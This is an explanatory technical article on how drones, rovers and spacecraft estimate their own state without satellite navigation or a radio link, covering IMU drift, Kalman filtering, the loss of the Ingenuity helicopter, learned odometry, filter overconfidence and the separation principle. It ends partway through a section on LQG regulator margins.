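# Learned controllers acting on wrong or late state estimates without an outside link

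## What does a vehicle know about its own state when it has no outside link?

To steer itself, a drone, rover or spacecraft must keep track on board of its position, speed and orientation. Satellite navigation usually supplies much of this information, and a radio link lets a person or a larger computer supply more. A vehicle with neither has to estimate its motion from its own sensors. Some of these vehicles also use a learned controller, a neural network trained mostly in simulation to turn information about the vehicle's motion into commands. The network computes its commands from the estimate, so an estimate that is wrong or out of date produces commands suited to a state the vehicle isn't in.

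A vehicle's state, written x, is the set of quantities that determine how it will move next: position, velocity, attitude (its orientation in space) and rotation rate. No sensor measures the whole state directly, so the onboard computer uses a state estimate, x̂. The estimation error is e = x − x̂. Nothing on board can compute e, because that requires the true state x.

Mars has never had a satellite navigation network, and Earth's has become less dependable because of jamming, which blocks its signals, and spoofing, which substitutes false ones. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* cites a UN Institute for Disarmament Research estimate that GPS spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500 per cent between January and August 2024. There is demand for vehicles that don't need satellite navigation. The US Navy, for example, has landed a drone on a pitching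 ship without GPS or pilot control, according to Eurasia Review's *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*.

### The control loop

A racing drone makes a good specimen, because it runs every stage of the loop on board and at speed. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe the system from Delft University of Technology that won the Abu Dhabi autonomous racing competition in April 2025. The rules banned any external positioning aid. One pass round the loop goes like this:

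1. The sensors take readings. A single camera delivers 90 images a second, the accelerometers 1,000 readings a second and the gyroscopes 2,000.
2. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to racing gates. Ordinary geometry then finds the corners of the gates and works out where the camera must be relative to them.
3. An estimator merges that position with the accelerometer and gyroscope readings into one state estimate.
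4. The learned controller, a small network with three layers of 64 neurons, takes in the estimate 500 times a second and outputs motor commands.
5. The motors change speed, the drone moves, and the sensors measure the new motion.

Because this is a loop, an error in the estimate changes the command, which changes the vehicle's motion. The sensors then measure motion that the error helped cause.

Bahnam and colleagues list as one weakness of their own system that the control network assumes a perfect state estimate, although the real estimate is always somewhat uncertain. Treating an estimate as exact is called certainty equivalence. A theorem called the separation principle justifies it for one class of linear systems.

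### What the sensors measure

An inertial measurement unit, or IMU, usually contains three gyroscopes and three accelerometers, one of each per axis. The gyroscopes measure rotation rate. The accelerometers measure acceleration combined with the effect of gravity, so a unit lying still on a table reads 9.8 m/s² upwards. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, describes how to compute position from these readings. The computer sums the rotation rates over time to get the attitude, uses the attitude to convert the accelerometer readings from the vehicle's axes to fixed ones, and subtracts gravity. It then sums the resulting acceleration over time to get velocity, and sums the velocity to get position. Each sum needs a starting value, which the IMU can't provide.

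A camera measures where recognisable points in the scene fall in its image, which gives their directions but not their distances. If the scene and the camera's path through it both doubled in size, every image would stay the same, so a single moving camera recovers the shape of its path but not its length in metres. The IMU provides the missing scale because its accelerometers measure acceleration in metres per second squared.

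The two sensors also fail in different conditions. Cameras work poorly in fast motion, in scenes with little texture and in extreme contrasts of light, and they deliver only about 100 images a second (Scaramuzza and Zhang, 2019, *Visual-Inertial Odometry of Aerial Robots*). An IMU's readings don't depend on the scene and arrive about 1,000 times a second, but a position computed from them alone soon drifts. Combining data from the two sensors to estimate motion is called visual-inertial odometry.

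A camera and an IMU together can determine scale only while the acceleration keeps changing. *Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry: Scale Observability Without Excitation* (2021) points out that at constant acceleration, which includes flying straight at a steady speed, the scale is unobservable, meaning that no amount of data from these two sensors can reveal it. A vehicle on a long traverse mostly flies this way. The paper calls the possible consequences for planning and control catastrophic.

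### How a Kalman filter combines them

The standard tool for merging the two is the Kalman filter. It alternates between predicting the state and correcting the prediction. In lightly simplified notation, the equations in *Speeding up backpropagation of gradients through the Kalman filter via closed-form expressions* (2023) are:

Predict: x̂⁻ₙ = F x̂ₙ₋₁ + B uₙ

Correct: x̂ₙ = x̂⁻ₙ + K (yₙ − H x̂⁻ₙ)

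The subscript n counts time steps, and x̂ₙ₋₁ is the estimate from the previous step. The matrix F advances that estimate by one step using the laws of motion. For example, a vehicle moving at 5 m/s will be 5 cm further on after 10 ms. The input uₙ contains the latest IMU measurements, and the matrix B converts them into a change of state. The result is the predicted state, x̂⁻ₙ. When a camera measurement yₙ arrives, the matrix H converts the predicted state into the expected measurement. The difference in the brackets is the innovation, and the Kalman gain K sets how much it changes the predicted state to give the new estimate x̂ₙ.

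The gain K depends on the covariance P, which is the filter's running estimate of the uncertainty in its own prediction, and on R, the assumed variance of the measurement noise. When the filter tracks a single quantity and the camera measures that quantity directly, K = P/(P + R). If the predicted position has a variance of 4 m² and the camera's position has a variance of 1 m², K is 0.8. If the camera then measures the drone's position as 2 m to the right of the prediction, the estimate moves 1.6 m to the right and its variance falls to 0.8 m². In the basic linear filter, the variance falls by the same amount whatever position the camera reports, because the formula for P includes the assumed noise levels but not the measurements.

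Rotations make a real vehicle's equations of motion nonlinear, so most vehicles use an extended Kalman filter, which replaces those equations with straight-line approximations around the current estimate. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how the Ingenuity helicopter also predicted and corrected its state on Mars. The navigation software computed the helicopter's motion from the IMU and corrected the result with up to 30 images a second. For each image, it looked up when the camera had taken it, predicted where known rocks and ripples should appear at that moment, and used the mismatch to adjust its estimates of position, velocity and attitude.

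### What goes when the link goes

The obvious loss is the satellite fix, a position whose error does not depend on how long the vehicle has been travelling.

A vehicle without an outside link also loses corrections from its operators. NASA's Perseverance rover relied on these corrections until February 2026. *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2026) describes how they worked. On long drives, the rover's position estimate could be off by as much as 35 m, and the rover might end a drive early because the estimate put it too close to dangerous ground. To correct the estimate, the rover sent a panorama to Earth, mapping experts matched it to images from orbit, and the team sent back the true location, which could take a day or more.

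Without a link, the vehicle must also do all its computing on board. To keep up with 90 images a second, the Delft racing drone gives its gate-finding network a window of 384 by 384 pixels, about 29 per cent as many pixels as the full image. It places that window using the current state estimate, so a bad estimate can also make the network look at the wrong part of the image.

A vehicle without a link can no longer fetch new shared maps or learn that an old one has changed, but it can still use a stored map. Perseverance now compares its own panoramas with orbital maps in its memory, and JPL reports that this takes about two minutes and locates the rover to within about 25 cm. In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, the algorithm found the right place every time. So a vehicle can have an absolute reference, a measurement tied to a fixed place, without a link. A rover can also stand still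 for two minutes to find one, which most aircraft can't. The racing drone's reference is a list of where the gates are supposed to be, so if someone moved a gate by half a metre, the drone's position estimate would tend to shift with it.

### How fast the error grows

Without an absolute reference to correct it, a vehicle's position error can grow without limit. The vehicle estimates each new position by adding a small step to the last one, so the errors in the steps accumulate.

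If a vehicle relies on an IMU alone and its accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, then after t seconds its velocity estimate is wrong by bt and its position estimate by ½bt². With b = 0.02 m/s², about a five-hundredth of gravity, the position error is 1 m after 10 seconds and 36 m after 60.

An error in attitude has a similar effect, because the computer subtracts gravity along the direction it has computed as vertical. If that direction is off by an angle ε, a part of gravity equal to g·sin(ε) remains and looks like a sideways acceleration. A tilt error of 0.1° leaves about 0.017 m/s², nearly as much as the accelerometer bias above. A gyroscope bias makes the tilt error grow with time, so the position error grows with the cube of time.

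| Source of error | Position error after 10 s | After 30 s | After 60 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerometer bias, 0.02 m/s² | 1.0 m | 9.0 m | 36 m |
| Constant tilt error, 0.1° | 0.86 m | 7.7 m | 31 m |
| Gyroscope bias, 0.01° per second | 0.29 m | 7.7 m | 62 m |
| Accelerometer noise (one standard deviation) | 0.02 m | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |

The gyroscope bias and the accelerometer noise in the table are about the size of the bias wander and the noise that Woodman measured on a small commercial IMU, the Xsens Mtx. (Woodman's own worked example prints 7.7 m after 30 seconds for a tilt of 0.05°. The formula gives 3.9 m, so a factor of one half seems to have gone missing.)

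Woodman also ran the whole calculation on 500 one-minute recordings from a stationary Mtx. The computed position ended an average of 152.67 m from the start. Only 1.76 m of that was vertical, which is the pattern expected when a small tilt error causes part of gravity to be counted as horizontal acceleration. Removing the accelerometer noise from the recordings made almost no difference. The device dates from 2007 and newer ones should drift less, but better sensors only reduce the size of the error, which still grows with the same powers of time.

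A camera greatly slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Gravity always points down, so the combined sensors can keep recovering roll and pitch, the two angles that describe tilt. With enough variation in the motion, they can also recover velocity. Scaramuzza and Zhang list four quantities as unobservable: yaw (the compass direction) and the three coordinates of global position. *Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry: Scale Observability Without Excitation* concludes that position and heading estimates always drift when there is noise, but that the drift is often acceptable for robots working over short distances. A heading error of one degree adds about 1.7 m of sideways position error for every 100 m the vehicle travels.

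A drone with a working camera and IMU can have accurate estimates of its tilt and speed, and fly steadily, while its position estimate is off by tens of metres. That error matters a great deal if the controller has to avoid a wall at a mapped position, but hardly at all if it only has to keep the drone upright.

### Four kinds of fault

Random noise scatters readings evenly around the true value, so it averages out over repeated camera measurements of the same thing. But gyroscope readings are summed over time to compute attitude, and their noise makes the result wander, with a typical error that grows as the square root of time. In Woodman's simulations, gyroscope noise was the largest single contributor to the drift.

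A bias is an offset that stays constant or changes slowly, for instance as the sensor warms up. Visual-inertial estimators normally estimate the IMU's biases and subtract them, which works as long as good camera measurements keep arriving to reveal the offset.

Gross errors are readings that have little relation to the true values. The Delft drone's accelerometers could measure at most 16 g, and in hard turns thrust, vibration and noise together exceeded that limit. The readings were then sometimes so wrong that the filter's estimate diverged within moments, and several flights ended in crashes. Electrical interference in the drone's camera cable also corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images across ten recorded flights.

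Even a correct measurement goes stale as the vehicle moves. The resulting position error is roughly the vehicle's speed multiplied by the measurement's age. The Delft drone reached 28 m/s. At that speed it travels 0.31 m in the 11 ms between two camera images and 2.8 m in a tenth of a second, and the gates it had to fly through were 1.5 m wide on the inside. An estimator can compensate for a known delay by working out where the vehicle was when the camera took the image, but this requires an accurate timestamp. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, a glitch lost one image and left every later one intact but with an inaccurate timestamp. The navigation software kept correcting for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter began to rock, at times by more than 20 degrees, although it landed safely.

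### Where learning enters

A neural network can be used in three places in this loop. It can be the controller, as in the Delft drone, where it takes the state estimate as input and replaces the hand-designed control law. Its errors then add to the estimator's.

The learned part can be the perception, which turns raw sensor data into part of the state estimate. The Delft drone also has learned perception, a network that finds the gates, with an ordinary Kalman filter between its two networks. Learned perception doesn't need a camera. In *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (2026), the IMU is the only motion sensor, and a network predicts how far the drone has moved over a short interval, with help from the drone's dynamic model. An extended Kalman filter then treats that prediction much as it would treat a camera measurement. The paper's method outperforms the previous best one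 on flight paths outside the training data, and the paper identifies poor generalisation to such paths as the weakness of earlier systems. An accelerometer doesn't have this weakness, because its accuracy doesn't depend on which flight path was used to calibrate it.

One network can also do both jobs. *SkyDreamer* (2025) presents a racing policy that maps pixels to motor commands without an accelerometer and has reached 21 m/s in real flight. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) describes a policy that receives camera images and its own last commands, and flies to the place shown in a goal image without explicit state estimation.

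A controller without an explicit state estimate still has to infer its state. The image-goal policy learned partly from a teacher network that had access to the true position and motion relative to the goal, and *SkyDreamer* can decode a state estimate from its network's internal activations. But engineers can inspect less in an end-to-end network than in a Kalman filter, which outputs a position and its covariance, both of which go into the flight log. An end-to-end network has no such output unless its designers build one in, and without it, an error in what the network encodes about position shows up only in how the drone flies.

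## How do onboard estimates go wrong, and can the vehicle notice?

A Kalman filter outputs a covariance with every estimate, which in principle shows how far the rest of the vehicle can rely on that estimate. Several common faults make the estimate worse without increasing the covariance. The vehicle can't compute its own estimation error, so it has to look for these faults indirectly, mainly by checking whether new measurements agree with its predictions. This check detects some faults quickly but misses others.

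### Too few features, and the loss of Ingenuity

When a camera has too few recognisable points in view, its corrections stop and the estimate drifts as it would on the IMU alone. Over a short gap the drift may not matter much. In *LBDU-VIO* (2026), a three-second loss of vision on recorded drone flights led to an average position error of 0.249 m with the raw IMU, and 0.158 m when a network corrected the IMU's biases.

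The same fault probably ended the Ingenuity helicopter's mission on Mars. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025) describes how Ingenuity tracked its motion with a camera pointing at the ground. The software stored the features in one image as temporary landmarks, matched later images against them, and picked a new set when too few still matched. Engineers had designed the tracker for flat, pebbly ground and a handful of flights. On flight 70, in December 2023, the helicopter crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024).

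The project's engineers told SpaceNews that the navigation system began to have trouble on that flight. The trouble triggered an emergency landing on flight 71. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times the sideways speed its designers had allowed for, apparently without damage. The team planned flight 72, on 18 January 2024, as a short vertical hop to determine the helicopter's location.

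According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered, took pictures, and started down 19 seconds after take-off. At around 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact. Photographs taken later indicate that it landed with a high horizontal speed, for which JPL gives no figure. The investigators think it most likely hit the slope of a sand ripple and pitched and rolled so fast that all four rotor blades snapped, but the data also fit other scenarios.

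About 12 seconds passed between the loss of features and the end of the flight. If the velocity estimate depended on the IMU alone for that long, an acceleration error of 0.04 m/s² would produce a velocity error of about 0.5 m/s, the full design allowance. A tilt error of about 0.6° produces an acceleration error of that size in Martian gravity.

Ingenuity used a conventional control law, not a learned controller, so the case is evidence about the estimation fault but not about how a neural network would have behaved. It does show that detecting a fault may not be enough. On flight 71 the software responded to the navigation trouble by landing, which requires a good velocity estimate.

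### Wrong matches, wrong assumptions and wrong readings

A tracker can also match features wrongly, even when it has plenty of them. If it pairs a rock in one image with a different but similar rock in the next, the filter receives a measurement of motion that never happened. A single wrong match is usually inconsistent with the rest and easy to discard. Repeating patterns are worse because, on a floor of identical 30 cm tiles, every match can be wrong by exactly one tile, and the matches are still consistent with each other.

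An estimator can match image features correctly and still miscalculate the vehicle's motion if it relies on a false assumption. Ingenuity's software assumed that the ground was flat. Over uneven ground, features at different heights cross the image at different rates, and NASA explains that the algorithm attributed those differences to the helicopter's own motion. The most significant result was an error in the estimated heading, which sent the helicopter in the wrong direction.

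A sensor saturates when the true value exceeds the largest one it can output. Suppose an accelerometer with a limit of 16 g, like the Delft racing drone's, undergoes 20 g for 50 ms. Its readings are 4 g too low, and the velocity estimate ends up off by about 2 m/s. Since the filter's prediction is built from IMU readings, the error can show up only when the next camera measurement arrives.

Calibration gives the software a set of fixed numbers, such as each sensor's scale, orientation and position on the frame. A hard landing or a repair can change the true values, leaving the stored ones wrong. For example, when a drone turns at 10 radians per second, an accelerometer mounted 5 cm from the centre of rotation measures an extra 5 m/s², which the software has to subtract. If the stored distance is wrong by 1 cm, the subtraction is wrong by 1 m/s², fifty times the accelerometer bias in the earlier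 drift table. This error lasts only as long as the turn, but racing drones turn often.

### Learned estimators outside their training data

Learned inertial odometry can lose accuracy when the vehicle moves in ways the training data didn't cover (*A Unified Inertial Encoder for Human and Humanoid Motion*, 2026). The loss can be large. In *VeloBins*, Azhari, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained five earlier methods and their own on each of four drone datasets. One of the earlier methods, designed for drone racing, had an average velocity error of 0.41 m/s on racing flights. Its error was 5.0 m/s on a dataset that includes free-form manoeuvres, where the average speed was only 1.5 m/s, so a constant estimate of zero would have been more accurate. Azhari and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting.

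Moving the sensor can increase estimation error as much as unfamiliar motion does. In *GINIO*, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network on data from a wheeled robot, then reinstalled the IMU in two new orientations, each turned by 90°. Its average position error rose from 0.105 m to 8.15 m, more than twice the length of the path. Their own network, built so that rotating its input rotates its output by the same amount, kept the error to 0.50 m.

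Kim and colleagues also rotated recorded IMU data in software. On recordings of people moving about, the error of one recent method rose from 1.55 m to 76.4 m. This test is harsh because the method assumes gravity-aligned input. On flights of a very small quadrotor, the error of a version of the same method rose only from 0.83 m to 1.27 m. How much the error grows evidently depends a great deal on the data and on how the network is used.

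A conventional tracker can detect a shortage of features by counting them. A neural network that estimates state from images or IMU data produces an estimate for any input, and the estimate has the same format even when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

### Overconfidence

An estimator is overconfident when its errors are larger than its covariance implies. The standard consistency test uses the normalised estimation error squared, or NEES:

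NEES = eᵀP⁻¹e

Here e is the estimation error and P is the covariance. For a single quantity, the NEES is e²/P, the squared error divided by the variance. An error of 0.6 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m gives 36. If the covariance is right, the average NEES equals the number of quantities in e, which is 1 for heading and 3 for velocity. A much higher average means overconfidence, and a much lower one means excessive caution.

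Calculating the NEES requires e, which depends on the true state. In a laboratory, a motion-capture system can provide a close substitute for the true state, so engineers can use the NEES to evaluate an estimator before flight. The vehicle has no such substitute in flight, so it can't use the NEES to detect a bad estimate.

Visual-inertial filters are notorious for underestimating their own errors. In *T-ESKF*, Tian, Hao and He (2025) compared a standard extended Kalman filter with a corrected one on public datasets. On one indoor drone recording, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) for heading was 680 with the standard filter and 0.96 with the corrected one. A value of 680 means errors about 26 times the standard deviation the filter reported. On another recording, the two values were 2,909 and 0.09. Both filters had the same average trajectory errors on the first recording, 0.75°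 in orientation and 0.06 m in position, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

The cause lies in the directions that the sensors can't observe. If the whole scene and the vehicle's path through it turned together about the vertical, every camera image and IMU reading would stay the same. No measurement can therefore reduce the uncertainty in global heading. A standard extended Kalman filter reduces it anyway, by a mechanism that Tian, He and Hao (2025), in *Unobservable Subspace Evolution and Alignment for Consistent Visual-Inertial Navigation*, trace step by step:

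1. The filter represents that turn as a direction in its state space, a list of small changes to attitude, position, velocity and landmarks. A landmark far from the origin moves further than a near one, so the direction depends on where the filter currently places everything.
2. A camera measurement arrives. The filter linearises its equations around the predicted state, and the information it gains correctly leaves the turn direction alone. The correction then moves the estimate.
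3. Another measurement arrives before the next prediction. The filter linearises around the new estimate, where the turn direction is slightly different, and the information it gains leaves that direction alone.
4. No single turn direction is now free of information from both measurements. The heading variance shrinks, although no sensor has measured heading.

The three directions for global position don't depend on the estimate, so they remain unobservable. Researchers first saw heading uncertainty fall without justification in an experiment where a stationary robot repeatedly measured the relative position of a newly seen landmark.

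One popular correction always linearises around the first estimate of each quantity, which keeps the turn direction fixed but works badly if the first estimate was poor. In Tian, Hao and He's simulations, this method failed in most runs on the longest trajectory. Their own filter rewrites the errors in coordinates where the turn direction is constant. With a correction of this kind, the heading still drifts, but the covariance grows with it.

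### Can a network estimate its own uncertainty?

A Kalman filter needs a noise covariance for each measurement, so many odometry networks output one alongside the velocity or displacement. The filter can use this covariance directly only if it is in physical units. *UNRIO* (2026) points out that some networks output only a relative confidence, which ranks measurements from better to worse but doesn't give the size of their errors.

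Azhari and colleagues found that a network's uncertainty estimates can be poorly calibrated even when the units are right. In the usual method, a separate part of the network outputs the variance, and training penalises variances that don't fit the errors. After fusion in an extended Kalman filter, only 61 per cent of velocity estimates had a normalised estimation error squared (NEES) within the range that should contain 95 per cent of them. In their alternative, the network spreads probability over 512 narrow velocity ranges, and the width of the spread is the uncertainty. Training pushes that width towards the actual error. This raised the figure to 73 per cent. The test flights came from the same datasets as the training flights, so the results provide little evidence about calibration in conditions the network has never met.

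Overestimating uncertainty also reduces accuracy. One variant of the network had an average velocity error of 0.17 m/s on racing flights, but its variances were far too large, so the filter gave its output little weight. The error after fusion was 0.53 m/s.

A designer can rescale a network's covariance, as *ALIVE-LIO* (2026) does before passing a learned velocity to a filter that also uses lidar. Its network doesn't receive the velocity estimate from the rest of the system, so it can't detect when its own output disagrees with that estimate. The calibration of the raw covariance also varied between recordings, so one fixed scaling factor can't correct it for all of them.

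### A test the vehicle can run

Unlike the estimation error, the innovation is available in flight. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, set out the usual test. In their notation the innovation is r, and its expected covariance is

W = HPHᵀ + R

The first term is the uncertainty in the predicted measurement and the second is the sensor noise. The filter computes rᵀW⁻¹r, which is the NEES formula with r in place of e and W in place of P. It rejects the measurement if the result exceeds a threshold from the chi-square distribution. The gate is the range of innovations that pass.

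Carpenter and D'Souza consider the test unnecessary for a purely linear estimator but essential for an extended Kalman filter, because a large innovation can push the filter's linear approximations outside the range where they hold. The test works well against sudden, isolated faults such as a single wrong match.

Gating has a dangerous side effect. Because the width of the gate depends on P, an overconfident filter can reject the measurements that would correct it, which engineers call lock-out. Suppose a filter tracks position along one axis, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m for both the prediction and the measurement. The innovation then has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 m, and a three-sigma gate accepts innovations up to 0.42 m. If the estimate is 0.6 m off, a correct measurement produces an innovation of 0.6 m, so the filter rejects it and the correct measurements that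 follow. With realistic noise, about one measurement in 25 would fall inside the gate by chance.

In this example, the gate reopens once the predicted standard deviation grows to 0.17 m. How long that takes depends on the process noise, the variance the filter adds at each prediction. At 0.005 m² per prediction it takes four predictions, and at 0.0001 m² it takes 200, or nearly seven seconds at 30 images a second. The error may be growing in the meantime. With the smaller process noise, the gate widens only as the square root of time, and an error that grew by 10 cm every second would stay outside it permanently.

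Late measurements can start the same process. According to *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs*, delay can make a filter reject an otherwise accurate measurement. At 5 m/s, a position that is 100 ms old is off by 0.5 m, which is outside the gate in the example.

If the covariance has become too small but the estimate still seems sound, Carpenter and D'Souza suggest resetting the covariance and keeping the estimate. In the example, resetting the standard deviation to 0.5 m would widen the gate to 1.5 m, and the first correct measurement would remove almost all of the 0.6 m error. However, the filter would also accept a wrong measurement up to 1.5 m from the estimate. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) also recommends underweighting, which limits how fast measurements shrink the covariance.

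According to Carpenter and D'Souza's handbook, no failure has ever been attributed to an extended Kalman filter across dozens of early NASA missions, more than a hundred Space Shuttle flights and many robotic missions. But some of the handbook's safeguards rely on people. For example, someone must send a command to switch on the setting that forces the filter to accept a type of measurement regardless of the test result. A vehicle without a link would have to decide for itself when to use that setting.

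### What innovation tests miss

An error in an unobservable direction produces no innovation. If a drone's estimates of its heading and of every landmark around it are all turned by 10°, the error won't affect its predictions of the next image. Only an independent reference, such as a stored map or a sighting of the sun, can expose the error.

A slowly growing bias does produce innovations, but small ones. Suppose the measured position in the same one-axis filter drifts by 1 cm per measurement, and there is enough process noise to hold the gain at 0.5. The estimate follows slightly behind the drift, and the average innovation settles at 2 cm (the drift per measurement divided by the gain), far inside the 42 cm gate. After 100 measurements, or about three seconds of images, the estimate is 1 m off and the drift alone has not triggered a rejection. The filter would have rejected a sudden 1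 m jump immediately.

Averaging the innovations over time is a slow way to detect the error. Their random scatter is 14 cm, so an average of 2 cm is three standard errors from zero only after about 450 measurements, when the estimate is already off by 4.5 m.

A second sensor can expose the drift if its errors are independent. If a camera and a lidar are mounted on the same bracket and the bracket bends, both give the same wrong direction, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The formula for W also assumes independence, because it adds the prediction's uncertainty to the sensor's, which is correct only when the two errors are unrelated.

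Learned odometry can break that assumption by design. In the arrangement Kim and colleagues describe, the filter subtracts its estimate of the IMU's bias from the readings and, in some versions, rotates them using its estimate of attitude. A network then estimates motion from the result, and the filter treats that estimate as a new measurement. In the versions that rotate the readings, an error in the filter's attitude affects both the prediction and the measurement that is supposed to check it. When Kim and colleagues added a 20° error to the attitude used for the rotation, the average position error after filtering was 4.85 m with a conventional network and 3.07 m with theirs. A more robust network reduces the position error, but its output still isn't an independent check on the filter's attitude.

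## When can the estimator and the controller be designed separately?

Some estimation errors pass every check a vehicle can run, so its controller will sometimes act on a wrong estimate without warning. Engineers often work out the best command as if the state were known exactly, build the best estimator they can, and connect the two. The separation principle, a theorem from the 1960s, shows that no other design does better on average for one class of problems.

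### The LQG problem

LQG stands for linear-quadratic-Gaussian. The linear part is the model of the vehicle and its sensors:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w

y = Cx + v

Here x⁺ is the state one time step later, u is the command and y is the measurement. The disturbance w (gusts, for example) and the sensor noise v are Gaussian with zero mean and known covariance, and the noise at each step is independent of the noise at every other step. The matrices A and C correspond to F and H in the earlier filter equations.

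The quadratic part is the cost, the average over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The first term penalises distance from the target state, which is zero here, and the second penalises effort. The designer chooses the weights Q and R (this R is unrelated to sensor noise). If x and u are single numbers, with Q = 4 and R = 1, being 1 m off target is penalised as much as a command of size 2.

If the vehicle could measure x exactly, the best controller would be the linear-quadratic regulator, u = −Kx. Its gain K depends on A, B, Q and R but not on the noise. The Kalman filter's gain, now written L to avoid confusion with K, depends on A, C and the noise covariances but not on Q or R. The LQG controller applies the regulator's gain to the filter's estimate, u = −Kx̂.

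### Why the command drops out of the error

With prediction and correction merged into one line, the estimator is

x̂⁺ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

Subtracting this from the equation for x⁺ gives the estimation error. The term Bu appears in both equations and cancels:

e⁺ = (A − LC)e + w − Lv

The error therefore evolves in the same way whatever the controller commands. To see what the error does to the vehicle, substitute x̂ = x − e into u = −Kx̂:

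x⁺ = (A − BK)x + BKe + w

The joint system of x and e has a matrix with the rows (A − BK, BK) and (0, A − LC). The zero block makes this matrix block triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of A − BK together with those of A − LC. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one pattern of motion grows or shrinks at each step, so the joint system is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude.

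The one-dimensional system x⁺ = 1.2x + u diverges without control. With K = 0.7 and L = 0.9, the two eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.3. If the vehicle starts exactly on target but its estimate is 1 m off, then without noise the estimation error shrinks to 0.3, 0.09 and 0.03 m over three steps. Acting on the wrong estimate, the controller pushes the vehicle 0.7 m off target in the first step, but this distance then shrinks to 0.56, 0.34 and 0.19 m over the next three.

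A suitable L exists only if the sensors can detect every error that wouldn't fade by itself. A drone with only a camera and an IMU can't detect errors in its global position and heading, so no choice of L stops them from drifting.

### Three claims that often run together

The block-triangular argument proves only joint stability. It works for any K that stabilises the control loop and any L that stabilises the estimator, even if they perform poorly, and it doesn't need Gaussian noise or a quadratic cost.

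A second claim is that the regulator gain and the Kalman filter together give the lowest possible average cost. This needs its own proof. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, the estimate x̂ minimises the estimation error, which is a different goal from minimising the control cost. For a single quantity, the proof goes as follows:

1. Completing the square turns the cost into a constant plus a positive multiple of the average of (u + Kx)². The constant covers the starting state and the disturbances, which no command can change.
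2. Replace x with x̂ + e. The average becomes that of (u + Kx̂)², plus K²P, where P is the variance of the error. The cross term vanishes because the error of a Kalman estimate is uncorrelated with anything the controller can compute from its measurements.
3. P doesn't depend on the command, because Bu cancelled. The controller can influence only the first term, and u = −Kx̂ makes it zero.

The remaining K²P term arises because the state is not known. No controller can avoid it, including a nonlinear one such as a neural network.

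The third claim, certainty equivalence, is that the best command is the same function of the estimate as it would be of the true state. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) treats it as a special case of separation, which requires only that the best command depend on the measurements through the estimate. Suppose a thruster's push is right on average but varies at random by 50 per cent, and the controller has one step to bring the position to zero. Larger commands make the final position vary more, so the best command is −0.8x̂ instead of −x̂. The controller still needs only the estimate, but acting as if everything were certain is no longer best.

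The three claims draw on different conditions:

| Condition | What it does in the proof | Claims that rely on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear dynamics | Lets the command cancel from the error | All three |
| Linear measurements that the command doesn't alter | Keeps the error equation linear and P independent of the command | Stability and optimality; certainty equivalence sometimes survives without it |
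| Known model | Makes the estimator's Bu equal to the vehicle's | All three |
| Gaussian noise of known covariance | Makes the Kalman estimate the best available | Optimality |
| Quadratic cost | Allows completing the square | Optimality and certainty equivalence |
| One decision-maker with full memory | Makes the error uncorrelated with every possible command | Optimality and certainty equivalence |

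Derpich and Yüksel note that the regulator gain is still right if the noise isn't Gaussian. But the best estimate is no longer a linear function of the measurements, so a Kalman filter can't compute it.

The last condition concerns the data available to the controller at each decision, which *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) identifies as the main factor in whether separation applies. In Witsenhausen's classic counterexample, two controllers act in turn, and the second doesn't know what the first measured. The problem is otherwise linear, quadratic and Gaussian, yet a nonlinear law beats the best linear one. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) cites it as a case where certainty equivalence fails.

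Control theorists say there is no dual effect when P doesn't depend on the command, so commands move the vehicle but don't change how much its sensors reveal. This condition fails for a drone that relies on a camera and an IMU, because it can determine scale only while its acceleration keeps changing. Its best command may include a manoeuvre that serves only to improve the estimate, but the LQG command never includes one. Where the command changes the measurement matrix, *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) even finds cases in which the LQG command is a local maximum of the cost.

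An influential 1974 theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse stated that, for linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, certainty equivalence holds if and only if there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof of one direction. In their counterexample, the sensor reports nothing at odd steps and only the sign of the state at even steps. The sign is most informative when the state is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the certainty-equivalent command, zero, happens to make it so. Certainty equivalence can therefore hold despite a dual effect, though a designer can hardly count on such a coincidence.

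### The regulator's margins

Vehicles never match their models exactly, so engineers also want to know how much mismatch a loop can tolerate. The gain margin is the range of factors m for which the loop stays stable when a command's true effect is m times its modelled effect. The phase margin is the smallest added lag, expressed as an angle, that makes the loop unstable.

With exact knowledge of the state, the regulator has generous margins. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, trace them to an inequality that Kalman proved. Break the loop at the command, feed in a sine wave of frequency ω and let g(iω) be the complex number that describes the size and phase of what comes back. Then, for a single command,

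|1 + g(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency

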